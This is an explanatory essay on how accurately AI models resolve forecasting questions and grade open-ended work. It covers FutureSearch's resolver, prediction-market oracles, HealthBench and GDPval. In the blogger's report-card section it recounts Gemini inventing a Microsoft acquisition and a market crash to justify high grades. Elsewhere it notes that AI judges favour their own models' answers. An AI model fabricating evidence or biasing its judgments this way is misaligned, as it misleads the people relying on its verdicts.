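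Finding no record of an event is sometimes good evidence that it didn't happen. The instructions in *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a test of how language models reason about missing information, allow a "no" on that basis only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. The Treasury's own list would meet this standard for the question about Venezuela-related sanctions, but the web search that led Gemini 3 Pro to the wrong verdict did not.

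*LLMpedia* (2026), a project that fact-checks a language model's encyclopedic knowledge, has its AI judge answer "insufficient" when the evidence doesn't mention a claim. According to its documentation, a naive judge would treat unmentioned claims as refuted and so mark too many claims false. When grading forecasts, the "insufficient" option can introduce a different bias. Events that never happened leave less evidence than events that did, so excluding every "insufficient" case would remove too many of the correct "no" verdicts.

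Weather forecasters have a similar problem. Pocernich, in *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*, points out that observers don't see every tornado, so the records contain too few of them. A forecaster who correctly predicts a tornado that nobody sees appears to have raised a false alarm.

#### Correcting the Brier score

If the error rates are known, the Brier score itself can be corrected, even when the errors are one-sided. Let r₀ be the chance that a grader marks an event true when it didn't happen, and r₁ the chance that they mark it false when it did. Ferro's corrected score for a forecast f is

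- [(1 − r₀)(1 − f)² − r₁f²] / (1 − r₀ − r₁) if the verdict is "true"
- [(1 − r₁)f² − r₀(1 − f)²] / (1 − r₀ − r₁) if the verdict is "false"

For the grader who misses 20% of events, r₀ is 0 and r₁ is 0.2. A forecast of 0.6 then scores 0.11 when the verdict is "true" and 0.36 when it is "false". Since 48% of the verdicts are "true", the average is 0.24, the same as with perfect grading. The correction is accurate only on average. It doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong, and it can give a single forecast a negative score.

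It also requires good estimates of both error rates, as does the related method in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018). Agreement between graders isn't enough to estimate these rates, since two graders who both default to "no" will agree about the events they both miss.

Ferro's formula also assumes that a grader's mistakes are unrelated to the forecast. That assumption failed in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), which scored heat forecasts for 2022 against two standard datasets of past temperatures. Under the same definition of a record, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record-breaking heat and HRES-fc0 contained 795,818, but only 317,268 cases were in both.

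Two AI weather models had better Brier scores for record heat than a leading physics-based model when judged by the HRES-fc0 dataset, but the physics-based model did better three days ahead when judged by ERA5. The AI models were trained on HRES-fc0, so they reproduced its peculiarities, especially in the mountains, and these counted as errors when compared with ERA5. After a correction that let the error rates vary with the forecast, the AI models scored better than the physics-based model on both datasets. They also did better when judged by readings from 5,778 weather stations, which supports the corrected result. A forecaster could gain the same kind of advantage on vague predictions by learning how a particular grader tends to read words like "widely".

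### Errors in reading the forecast

When a forecast uses words like "likely", a reader has to supply the probability, which adds another source of error. Suppose the reader's number differs from what the forecaster meant by a random amount that averages zero. The expected Brier score then rises by the variance of that amount. A standard deviation of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the score, and averaging three independent readers' numbers reduces this to about 0.013. Forecasters who write down a number avoid this penalty.

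Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared forecasts in US intelligence reports with those from a prediction market. They took 99 questions from 41 reports and posted them on the market, where intelligence staff bet points on what would happen. Five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probability implied for each question, and most questions received estimates from two or three of them. The average gap between the probability and the outcome was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the market.

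The traders' newer information probably doesn't explain the market's lead over the reports. That lead was smallest on the questions that were posted longest after the report came out, where newer information should have helped the traders most.

The readers often disagreed about what a report meant, and their estimates differed by 0.5 or more on 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers. But random misreading can't explain the market's lead, because Stastny and Lehner didn't square the gaps between forecasts and outcomes. Reading a forecast too high therefore changes its score by as much as reading it too low by the same amount, in the opposite direction, so random misreadings cancel out on average.

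But a measure that doesn't square the gaps between forecast and outcome also rewards extreme forecasts. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so someone who answered 0% every time would have had an average gap of about 0.18 and beaten both the reports and the market. The market put 68 of the events at 40% or below, compared with 48 for the reports as the analysts read them, which probably explains some of the market's lead. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Stastny and Lehner say that Brier scores, which do square the gaps, gave substantively the same result.

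A grader who defaulted to "no" would also have helped the market. In *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on the study, Mandel (2019) notes that the researchers could have checked whether independent graders agreed on the outcomes. But grading errors probably didn't decide the result, because the market led by 0.107 on the 71 precisely worded questions and by 0.127 on the 28 vague ones.

#### The dispute over the readers

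Mandel's main objection is that the study may have measured the readers instead of the reports. Each reader gave a personal forecast before reading a report and estimating what it implied. The forecasts and estimates had a correlation of 0.52. The personal forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, close to the market's 0.188, while the estimates scored 0.252. Mandel concluded that the study couldn't show whether the market was more accurate than the reports.

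Lehner and Stastny (2019) argue in *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* that readers' personal forecasts and their estimates of what the reports implied would be correlated even without bias, because both are forecasts of the same events. They compared each reader's personal forecasts with other readers' estimates, where this kind of bias is impossible. That correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both numbers came from the same reader. By their rough calculation, readers' own views explained about 12% of the variation in their estimates.

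They also reject the idea that a report has one correct reading, because an author who writes "fair chance" may not have had any number in mind. They therefore measured how accurate the reports were as readers understood them.

The reply is convincing evidence that the readers did more than repeat their own opinions, but it also limits what the study can show. If officials read reports as these five analysts did, they would have done better to consult the market. The report writers may still have been no worse at forecasting than the traders, because some of the error could have come from the readers. Mandel proposes a more direct test in which analysts and the market answer the same questions, and the analysts either give numbers or choose from seven official phrases with fixed numerical ranges.

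## How an AI resolver works and how accurate it is

In the best-documented test of an AI resolver, about 95% of its verdicts were correct, but other AI agents had first removed the unclear questions. In tests on prediction-market questions without this screening, most published accuracy figures are between 70% and 90%.

The 95% figure comes from Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch.

### Writing and screening the questions

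The process started with 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large US companies. An agent read each text, searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions. Without the web search, models had invented sources and proposed questions about events that were already decided, such as whether a space mission would launch in 2025 when its operator had moved it to 2026.

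A second agent turned each of the 14,073 rough questions into a full one, with definitions, start and end dates, and a source that should exist on December 31, 2025. Three more agents then checked it:

- **Quality:** Would more research lead to a better forecast?
- **Ambiguity:** Are the terms, dates and thresholds defined, and would ten people who looked at the question and its source broadly agree on the outcome?
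- **Resolvability:** Can the agent open the source now, and could a similar agent use it to resolve the question later?

The top resolvability rating meant that the agent put the chance of success above 95%. About 11% of the drafts, or 1,499 questions, passed all three checks and weren't duplicates.

The ambiguity check predicts inter-rater reliability but doesn't measure it. A model guessed whether ten people would agree, and nobody asked ten people.

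### Three agents and a tiebreaker

In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched each question separately. Two had the same prompt and the third had a different one. If all three agreed, their verdict was final. Otherwise, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 researched the question as a tiebreaker.

The prompt required agents to read the resolution criteria extremely literally, even where a looser reading seemed reasonable. Each agent had to list its searches and write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost money betting on the question. It also had to point out the weakest steps in that argument so a person could find mistakes quickly.

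The resolver marked 436 questions yes (29%) and 1,058 no (71%), and annulled 5. The three Gemini agents did not all agree on 131 questions (8.7%). The two agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70, so they gave the same answer about 95% of the time. The agent with the different prompt disagreed with each of the others on 100 to 102 questions, so most of that disagreement would probably have occurred even if all three had used the same prompt.

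When two Gemini agents outvoted the third, Opus agreed with the majority 74% of the time. It overrode the majority on roughly 30 questions, about 2% of the full set.

Opus made all five annulments, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled nothing. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to a bias in Gemini 3 Pro, but the prompt may have contributed. The prompt calls for a yes or no and mentions annulment only in the instructions for defending the verdict and describing its weaknesses.

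### The audit of 100 verdicts

An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand and disagreed with the resolver on four of them:

| Resolver's verdict | Expert's verdict | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes or no | Annulled | 2 |

Bosse and colleagues found 4 errors in 100 checks but published an error rate of 4.9% because they began by treating every possible error rate as equally likely. Under that assumption, the estimate after finding k errors in n checks is (k + 1) / (n + 2), or 5/102 here. The 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. Across all 1,499 questions, that means about 73 wrong verdicts, with a range of 24 to 147. The interval includes 6.25%, the error rate at which the worse of the two forecasters in the earlier example began to win.

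The resolver was right on 95 of the 97 questions (98%) that the expert could answer, but it annulled only one of the three that the expert annulled. The two missed annulments made up half of its errors.

The audit sample's rate of one in three probably overstates how often the resolver recognizes a defective question. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their 1,499 questions, or about 58, need annulling. The resolver annulled five, so it probably caught fewer than one in ten. The audit sample happened to include one of those five, which raised its rate.

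Of the two wrong yes-or-no verdicts, one was a false yes and the other a false no, but two errors are too few to show that the resolver is equally accurate for events that happened and events that didn't. About 29 of the 100 sampled events probably happened, and the resolver missed one of them, a miss rate of about 3%. With so few events, the true rate could be as high as 17%. Correcting forecasters' scores with Ferro's formula would require a much more precise estimate.

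Manual checking took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI, and the slowest question took 55. Lehner's graders averaged about the same time per statement. At that rate, checking all 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours, so checking a sample makes sense. But a random sample of 100 would contain only about nine questions on which the agents disagreed, too few to show whether the tiebreaker improved the verdicts.

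### Where the resolver fails

Bosse and colleagues found that AI agents struggle with websites that require filling in a form or clicking to load content, and with finding specific figures in long PDFs. The agents often found the same information on other pages, though they sometimes misread those pages. The hardest questions depended on a database or on showing that an obscure event had not happened. For example, one question was whether the EU or Italy would formalize financing or publish a tender for an East African extension of the Blue-Raman undersea cable. Few newspapers would report that neither had done so.

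#### The OFAC question

The question about Venezuela-related sanctions has both difficulties. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the list of people and organizations whose assets the United States blocks.

To answer yes, a resolver needs five names with a connection to Venezuela that OFAC added to its list between October 15 and December 31, 2025, under an executive order on terrorism or one on the drug trade. News coverage may not be enough, because an article could name two prominent people and leave out the companies that OFAC listed with them, or not mention which order OFAC used.

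To answer no, a resolver has to check every addition in those 11 weeks and show that fewer than five qualify, which is possible only with OFAC's own records.

If all three Gemini agents were misled by an empty Google search, they agreed with one another and the tiebreaker never ran.

An empty search is much better evidence about some events than others. Let p be the probability that an event happened, before any search, and s the chance that a search would find it if it did. After an empty search, the probability that it happened is

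p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + 1 − p]

Suppose p is 0.29, the share of these questions that resolved yes, and a search finds no sign of the event. If the event would have been front-page news and s is 0.99, the probability that it happened falls to 0.4%, so answering no is safe. If the event is a bureaucratic step that a search would find only half the time, the probability is still 17%, so about one in six of these "no" verdicts would be wrong.

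This habit does little harm to a resolver's accuracy on most of the questions in the set, because 71% of them resolved no. Many were about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, and the answer was almost always no. A resolver that answered no to every question without doing any research would have been about 71% accurate.

#### Snippets and old web pages

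Gemini 3 Pro tended to rely on search snippets, even though its prompt instructed agents to find the source named in the criteria. Bosse and colleagues found that the model followed instructions poorly in general.

One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 grants from a road-safety program on its awards pages between October 15 and December 31. The resolver was working in January, when the current page couldn't prove what had been there in December. Gemini checked the current page, found a "last updated" date from the right period and gave a verdict. Opus did better, either concluding that the current page couldn't settle the question or finding copies from the right dates in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, depending on the prompt.

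### What "95% accurate" covers

The 95% applies to about a ninth of the questions the agents drafted. Many of the other 12,574 may have been dull, impossible to check or duplicates rather than ambiguous, and the published total doesn't separate these groups. But the screening should have removed the questions graders were most likely to disagree on. For example, Stratfor's prediction that Iran would back down would almost certainly have failed the ambiguity check.

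The screening also removed questions that would have been hard for the resolver. For a question to pass, one agent had to judge that a similar agent would have more than a 95% chance of resolving it. The audit then found about 95% accuracy on the questions that passed. That is a good result for the screening, but it is weak evidence of how the resolver would have done on the rejected questions.

The audit contains no evidence about vague wording. The expert annulled three questions, all of which lacked data. A government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources didn't publish the required figures for the other two.

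Some ambiguous questions still passed the screening. Bosse and colleagues had expert forecasters rate 149 of the questions. The forecasters accepted 75.2% and rejected 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting and 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. That last figure is higher than the 3% the expert annulled in the audit, but both could be right. An ambiguous question can still be easy to grade if the outcome is far from any plausible threshold, as it was for Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality.

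*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that FutureSearch later removed another 82 questions that had ambiguous criteria, a risk of an incorrect verdict, an answer forecasters could have known in advance, or misleading timing. The original Gemini 3 Pro forecasts had a Brier score of 0.134 on the full set and 0.138 on the remaining 1,417 questions. The removed questions must therefore have been easier to forecast than average, with a Brier score of roughly 0.06. This suggests that the answers to many of them were already knowable.

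One expert supplied the audit's reference verdicts, so the audit doesn't show how often two people would have disagreed about these questions. Just two mistakes by the expert could account for half of the errors attributed to the resolver, or could hide two errors that the resolver also made.

#### Precise questions can still get opposite verdicts

The person or model that writes a precise question about a vague idea has to choose what the idea means. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) show in *CruxBench* how much this choice can matter. They took 293 Polymarket questions and had eight AI models each write a related question whose answer would be an early clue to the original one.

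The models' questions often covered the same idea but defined it differently. When two questions were very similar in meaning and both used a numerical threshold, the thresholds differed 84% of the time. Among very similar pairs, 24% received opposite verdicts. The resolver's mistakes may explain some of these opposite verdicts, but probably not most, since it was right about 97% of the time.

One Polymarket question was whether anyone would return jewels stolen from the Louvre. Claude Opus 4.6's question was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek V3.1's was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. Either could pass for a precise version of "Will police catch the thieves?" Police arrested two suspects on October 25, and formal charges followed four days later. If both questions had closed on October 27, the first would have resolved yes and the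 second no.

### Other AI resolvers

Dai and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a news search tool to resolve the models' questions. Their prompt, unlike FutureSearch's, told the resolver to leave a question unresolved whenever it was uncertain. A verdict required an explicit statement that matched the criteria, a reliable date, and either a high-quality source or several sources that agreed. The resolver left 192 of 2,344 questions (8.2%) unresolved, compared with 0.3% for FutureSearch's resolver.

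People checked about 160 of the resolver's verdicts and found that 96.9% were correct. The 95% interval is about 93% to 99%, so this isn't good evidence that the resolver was more accurate than FutureSearch's. The checkers also reviewed the resolver's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to accept its verdicts.

Dai and colleagues looked at 50 of the questions without a verdict. Half depended on data that the news search couldn't supply, such as an app's revenue on a given day, and another 18% on events or data that came too late. The remaining 32% asked about things that were hard to observe. One asked whether at least two women would appear on *Time* covers during a set period, which takes only two covers to prove true but a check of every cover to prove false. Leaving such questions unresolved avoids the OFAC mistake, but it also removes more correct "no" verdicts than correct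 "yes" ones.

FutureSearch has continued to rely on automated verdicts. Its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, BTF-3, for which the company generates and resolves questions entirely automatically. The paper gives no new error rate. The benchmark has since grown to 2,386 questions (FutureSearch, 2026). The company has tested newer models on it as forecasters, but their forecasting scores don't show how accurately they would resolve questions.

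#### Questions from prediction markets

The figures are lower for market questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people trade on future events. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in some places and GPT-4o in others. Each model was 81% to 82% accurate when compared with Kalshi's official outcomes. A vote weighted by the models' confidence raised accuracy to 83.4%. Answering no every time would have been 59% accurate.

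Kalshi's questions have written criteria, so vagueness is unlikely to be the main reason for the lower accuracy. The three models were weaker than FutureSearch's and couldn't search for themselves. They all received the same web sources, up to ten for each question. For a question about whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 by the start of 2026, every source was a forecast from 2023 or 2024. The index had passed that level, but all three models answered no because they saw no report that it had. They made the same mistake about whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, because none of their sources mentioned him. Both questions are clear, and a single search for the right fact would probably have settled either one.

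The models' verdicts were right 88% of the time when all three agreed and 58% of the time when they split, so a split is a useful warning that the verdict may be wrong.

Kota also had the models read one another's arguments and reconsider. Accuracy in this version was about 76%, a drop of about seven percentage points that Kota blames on persuasive but wrong arguments. The published counts don't support that explanation. After reading the arguments, the models changed 45 answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two correct answers out of 3,567. Almost all of the drop must have come before the debate, so this experiment doesn't show that debate makes resolvers less accurate.

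Companies that sell or run resolution systems have published their own results. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports that a resolver running on GPT-4o was 89.3% accurate on 1,660 market outcomes. Kota reports that the resolver was 99.7% accurate on sports but only about 84% on politics, and that the test included only markets with more than $100,000 in trading. Heavily traded events usually get more news coverage, which makes them easier to check.

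UMA (2025), whose token holders settle Polymarket disputes, reported that a bot that proposes outcomes was more than 90% accurate. An earlier prototype was only about 60% accurate, partly because it couldn't reliably collect information from the web, according to a separate UMA post. Kota puts the newer bot's accuracy at about 90% in one place and about 78% in another, so the true figure is uncertain.

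### Disputed market questions

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested AI resolvers on 259 Polymarket questions where someone had challenged the proposed outcome. They had five models with web access answer each question three times, then compared each model's most common answer with UMA's final result.

| Model | Matched UMA's result | Gave the same answer all three times |
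|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Wen and colleagues measure how often a model matches UMA's decision, which can itself be wrong. One disputed market, with more than $200 million in trading, was about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others pointed out that it wasn't a matching set and that he wore no tie. UMA's token holders decided the answer was no, so a model that answered yes would be marked wrong.

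The models may also have seen the result. The researchers relied on a prompt instruction to use only information from before UMA's decision, whereas Kota filtered the sources by date. A model that found an article about how a dispute ended could match UMA without interpreting the rules. The figures are therefore best read as an upper estimate of how often these models would reach UMA's verdict independently.

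Wen and colleagues also gave four models the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets, and asked which ones people would dispute. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It identified only about a third of the disputed markets.

Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mostly from later events and conflicting reports rather than from unclear rules. That fits Heinlein's prediction about space travel, which became ambiguous only after astronauts had gone and tourists hadn't. But the models may just be bad at noticing which words will cause trouble. In either case, an AI ambiguity check that looks only at wording would miss many of the questions that people later dispute. FutureSearch's agents could search the web and open the sources, but nobody has tested how well their ratings predict disagreement between human graders.

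## How AI judges compare with people on open-ended material

Most AI resolvers work from written resolution criteria, but a grader of old predictions often has only a sentence to go on. Few people have checked how closely a language model's verdicts on such sentences match human ones. In the closest test, which was very small, Spicer, at the forecasting organization Sage, tried to automate Arb's scoring of science fiction writers' predictions. Researchers have run much larger comparisons on other open-ended material, such as medical advice and professional work, where skilled people also disagree.

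### Reproducing Arb's scores

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks. To see whether a model could do part of that work cheaply, Spicer gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, a newspaper article by Asimov. Spicer asked them to pick out the predictions about technology and score them on Arb's scale of 0 to 2.

Arb had found 14 predictions in the article. In the run that Spicer reports, the model found 15, which covered 10 of Arb's 14. Arb and the model gave the same score to seven of those 10.

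The model missed two predictions about fertility, one about a space station and one about a return to the Moon. Spicer suspects that it excluded the fertility predictions as unrelated to technology and merged the other two with similar predictions about space. If so, some of the misses came from a difference between Arb and the model over where one prediction ends and the next begins, which also occurs between people.

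The number of predictions the models found also changed from run to run. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 in the same article, even though Spicer had chosen settings meant to make its output repeatable. The newer o1 was steadier, finding 12 to 17. An accuracy score is the share of predictions graded correct, so a futurist's score could change between runs even if the model graded each prediction the same way whenever it found it.

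Seven matches out of 10 is very weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%, which is consistent with either poor or very good agreement with Arb. Some matches would also happen by chance. Arb graded 44% of Asimov's long-range predictions as wrong. If this article was typical, a model that answered "wrong" every time would have about a 9% chance of matching seven or more.

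Spicer had also adjusted the prompt several times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, and didn't test the final version on a second article. The seven matches therefore partly reflect how well the prompt fits these 10 predictions. Spicer expected that adding more examples would raise agreement to about 90%.

That figure would show that a model can imitate Arb, not that it can grade well. Arb originally marked Heinlein's "giant radar net" prediction right, then agreed that this was a mistake. A model tuned to Arb's original spreadsheet would have been rewarded for making the same mistake. Before the adjustments, Spicer's model was generally harsher than Arb. Dan Luu also thought Arb had been too generous, so the model's harshness may have been justified, and tuning would have removed it.

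### Newer models as graders of old predictions

GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024. In December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, to grade ten-year-old comments from Hacker News, a technology forum. Grading 930 discussions took about an hour and cost $58 (Karpathy, 2025, *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*).

The model was prompted to research what had happened since and then give commenters letter grades. According to the project's website, *HN Time Capsule* (2025), the model had a web browser. Karpathy's code then ranked the commenters by their average grades.

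The prompt didn't define an A or a D or require a comment to contain a prediction, and it let the model choose whom to grade. In the project's *Hall of Fame*, the top-ranked commenter received one A+ for foresight, being "very accurate about the need for real generics" in the programming language Go, and another partly for an argument, a "good functional-abstraction performance example". The ranking therefore seems to mix being right about the future with explaining things well. The model also had to grade people by username, and some are well known in the software industry, so their reputations could have influenced the grades.

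Karpathy tried one discussion by hand first and thought the model's analysis was better and more detailed than a person's would be. The project is good evidence that this kind of grading is now cheap, but we can't tell from it how accurate the grading is, because no human graders independently marked the same comments.

A smaller exercise does allow a comparison. The blogger dantaylorwatt, in *AI predictions 2025 report card*, gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same 16 predictions about AI in 2025 and asked for a grade for each. The blogger, who had made the predictions, graded them too. Many were vague, such as "Character consistency in AI visuals will become trivial". These figures come from the 64 published grades, all out of 10:

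| Grader | Average grade | Same grade as the blogger | Average gap from the blogger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.1 | 5 of 16 | 0.8 |
| Claude | 6.4 | 12 of 16 | 0.4 |
| Gemini | 7.9 | 6 of 16 | 1.9 |
| The blogger | 6.1 | | |

The largest disagreement arose because Gemini invented an acquisition, not because of vague wording. The prediction was that Microsoft or Amazon would acquire a major AI startup. Claude and the blogger gave it 0, ChatGPT gave it 1, and Gemini gave it 10, claiming that Microsoft had bought a company called Synapse AI for $9.5 billion. When the blogger challenged it, Gemini replied that its search results stopped in August and that it had made up the purchase to fill the gap. It had also made up a market crash to justify a 9 for the prediction that the AI investment bubble would start to deflate.

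Even without those two predictions, Gemini's average was a point above the blogger's. One reason was that Gemini interpreted vague thresholds generously. The blogger had predicted that Amazon's assistant would become "the in-home default for many". Gemini gave this 7 because an improved version had launched, while the others gave it 3 or 4 because few people were using it.

Claude's grades and the blogger's aren't independent, since each could have influenced the other, so their 12 matches are less impressive than they look. The blogger published each grade with comments such as "I agree with Claude". The blogger also gave the same overall grade as Claude, 6.8, although the blogger's 16 individual grades average only 6.1. Claude's summary mentions a mid-year grade of 5.8, so Claude may have found the blogger's earlier assessment.

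### HealthBench and its physicians

None of these exercises measured how often people would have agreed with one another, so it is hard to say whether the models did well. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, includes figures for how often people agree with one another and how often models agree with people. It tests how well AI systems answer health questions, using criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether an answer tells the user to seek emergency care. A grader reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion.

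In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. Exactly two physicians graded 94% of the cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Lehner's two graders disagreed at a similar rate, 21%, but the material is so different that this may be a coincidence.

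Percent agreement would be a misleading way to test an AI judge here. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would match a physician 77% of the time, about as often as two physicians match each other (77.5%).

HealthBench therefore uses macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, one calculates

F1 = 2 × (cases where both graders gave that verdict) / (2 × that number + cases where they disagreed)

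and then averages the two results. The judge that always answers "met" has an F1 of 0.87 for "met" but 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44. For two typical physicians, the rates above imply about 0.85 for "met" and 0.51 for "not met", or 0.68 overall. *ClinConsensus* (2026) and *LiveMedBench* (2026), two later medical tests, use the same statistic because it gives the rarer verdict equal weight.

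GPT-4.1, which OpenAI used as HealthBench's grader, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Its macro-F1 against the physicians was 0.709, while the physicians' macro-F1 against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so their disagreements didn't come mainly from some being stricter than others. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the other 81.8% was specific to the case or random.

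Missing information did make disagreement more likely. Other physicians had labeled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases where physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Physicians can evidently agree on how to grade an answer to an unsettled medical question if the question is clear. This supports the idea that unclear wording also makes graders of predictions disagree. But the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it had some other cause.

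### A Japanese version with newer models

In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan and tested much newer AI judges. For each conversation, two physicians who hadn't written its criteria independently graded one AI answer. They agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria that both graded (kappa 0.51, macro-F1 0.756).

A group that included physicians then settled the disagreements to produce reference verdicts. Hisada and colleagues compared nine AI graders (five models, some with different settings) with this reference. The graders' macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.795 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. All nine scored higher than the physicians, who scored 0.756.

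The physicians' figure compares two people who both make mistakes, while the models' figures compare each model with verdicts that a group had already corrected. The figures therefore don't show that the models graded better than the physicians. Compared with the same corrected verdicts, the two physicians score 0.858 and 0.898, higher than every model.

That comparison is unfair in the other direction. When two physicians split on a yes-or-no question, the reference must match one of them. Their average accuracy is therefore (1 + 0.756) / 2 = 0.878, provided the group left their shared verdicts alone, even if it settled every dispute by tossing a coin. A physician who had no part in setting the reference would probably score between 0.76 and 0.88. All nine models fall in that range, which suggests they were roughly as good as a physician.

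In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians independently graded 159 AI answers. The researchers then compared each physician's grades with the verdict of the other two, and a fourth physician settled any split between those two. This is a better way to make the comparison because no physician helps set the standard for their own score.

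The same researchers' rule for accepting their AI grader is more doubtful. The grader passes if its macro-F1 is at least as high as the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the 95% confidence interval for its macro-F1 includes the physicians' average. Testing fewer answers widens the interval, so a mediocre grader would be more likely to pass a smaller test.

### GDPval and its professionals

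Physicians using HealthBench have a written criterion, whereas graders in OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) decide which of two pieces of work is better. GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. A typical task takes a professional about a day. For 220 of the tasks, professionals in the same occupation compared an AI system's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Comparisons took more than an hour on average, and usually three people graded each piece of AI work.

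OpenAI also trained an AI judge, based on GPT-5, to make these comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value of 1 if the grader preferred the AI system's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is then

agreement = 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

so a tie paired with a preference counts as half a match. The professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and the AI judge agreed with them 65.7% of the time.

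The 5.1-point gap between the professionals and the AI judge is larger than it looks because the scale effectively starts at 50%. A judge that called every comparison a tie, without opening the files, would always get at least half credit. The professionals are 20.8 points above 50%, and the AI judge is 15.7 points above it, about three quarters as much.

The 65.7% also excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the AI judge couldn't grade reliably for reasons such as needing internet access. The judge agreed with people less when it graded work by OpenAI's most capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models favor their own answers. Such a bias would be a serious problem in a contest between AI forecasters if one of them used the same model as the judge. OpenAI offers the judge as a cheaper alternative to professionals but doesn't consider it a full substitute. A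 judge built on a 2026 model might do better.

### Short answers with a known outcome

Models agree with people much more closely when they only have to check an answer against a correct one. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had AI systems answer multiple-choice exam questions without seeing the options. Another model then judged whether each answer meant the same as the official one.

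Two of the researchers graded by hand the answers to 493 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test, and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which is like Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two graders' combined rate of "correct" verdicts. The two human graders agreed with each other almost perfectly, and the best models agreed with a human grader about as well.

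The benefit of seeing the official answer is clearest on math problems, where a computer program can check the verdicts. DeepSeek V3 had a pi of 0.98 when it could see the official answer and 0.72 when it had to judge answers without it. On the other two tests, when strong models judged without the official answer, more than 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers. A judge that erred this way would give futurists too much credit, whereas FutureSearch's resolver tended to answer "no" when it found nothing. So it isn't safe to assume that AI judges all err in the same direction.

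These results apply only to questions with one clear answer. The researchers first used a model to discard MMLU-Pro questions that make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following options is correct?" The human graders then dropped any question they considered unspecific or thought had several correct answers. This removed many questions about law, psychology and history, which are probably more like a futurist's predictions than the remaining math and science questions.

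The same team used this method for forecasts in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model on about 52,000 questions that AI systems had written from news articles. Their example of such a question, which is too recent to be in the training set, is who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025. The answer was Yulia Svyrydenko. The answers were usually one to three words long, so grading a forecast mostly meant recognizing different versions of the same name.

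Two models grading the forecasts agreed on about 97% of them, and the researchers checked by hand and found that at least 95% of the verdicts were accurate. But another model had already removed 60% of the draft questions, most often because the article didn't clearly establish the answer. The team also left out long written forecasts, because "it is unclear how to grade these". Stratfor's paragraph on Iran is a forecast of this kind.

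### What it means to match human agreement

The comparisons differ too much to rank the models by their results:

| Test | Graders' task | People | Statistic | People with each other | Models with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
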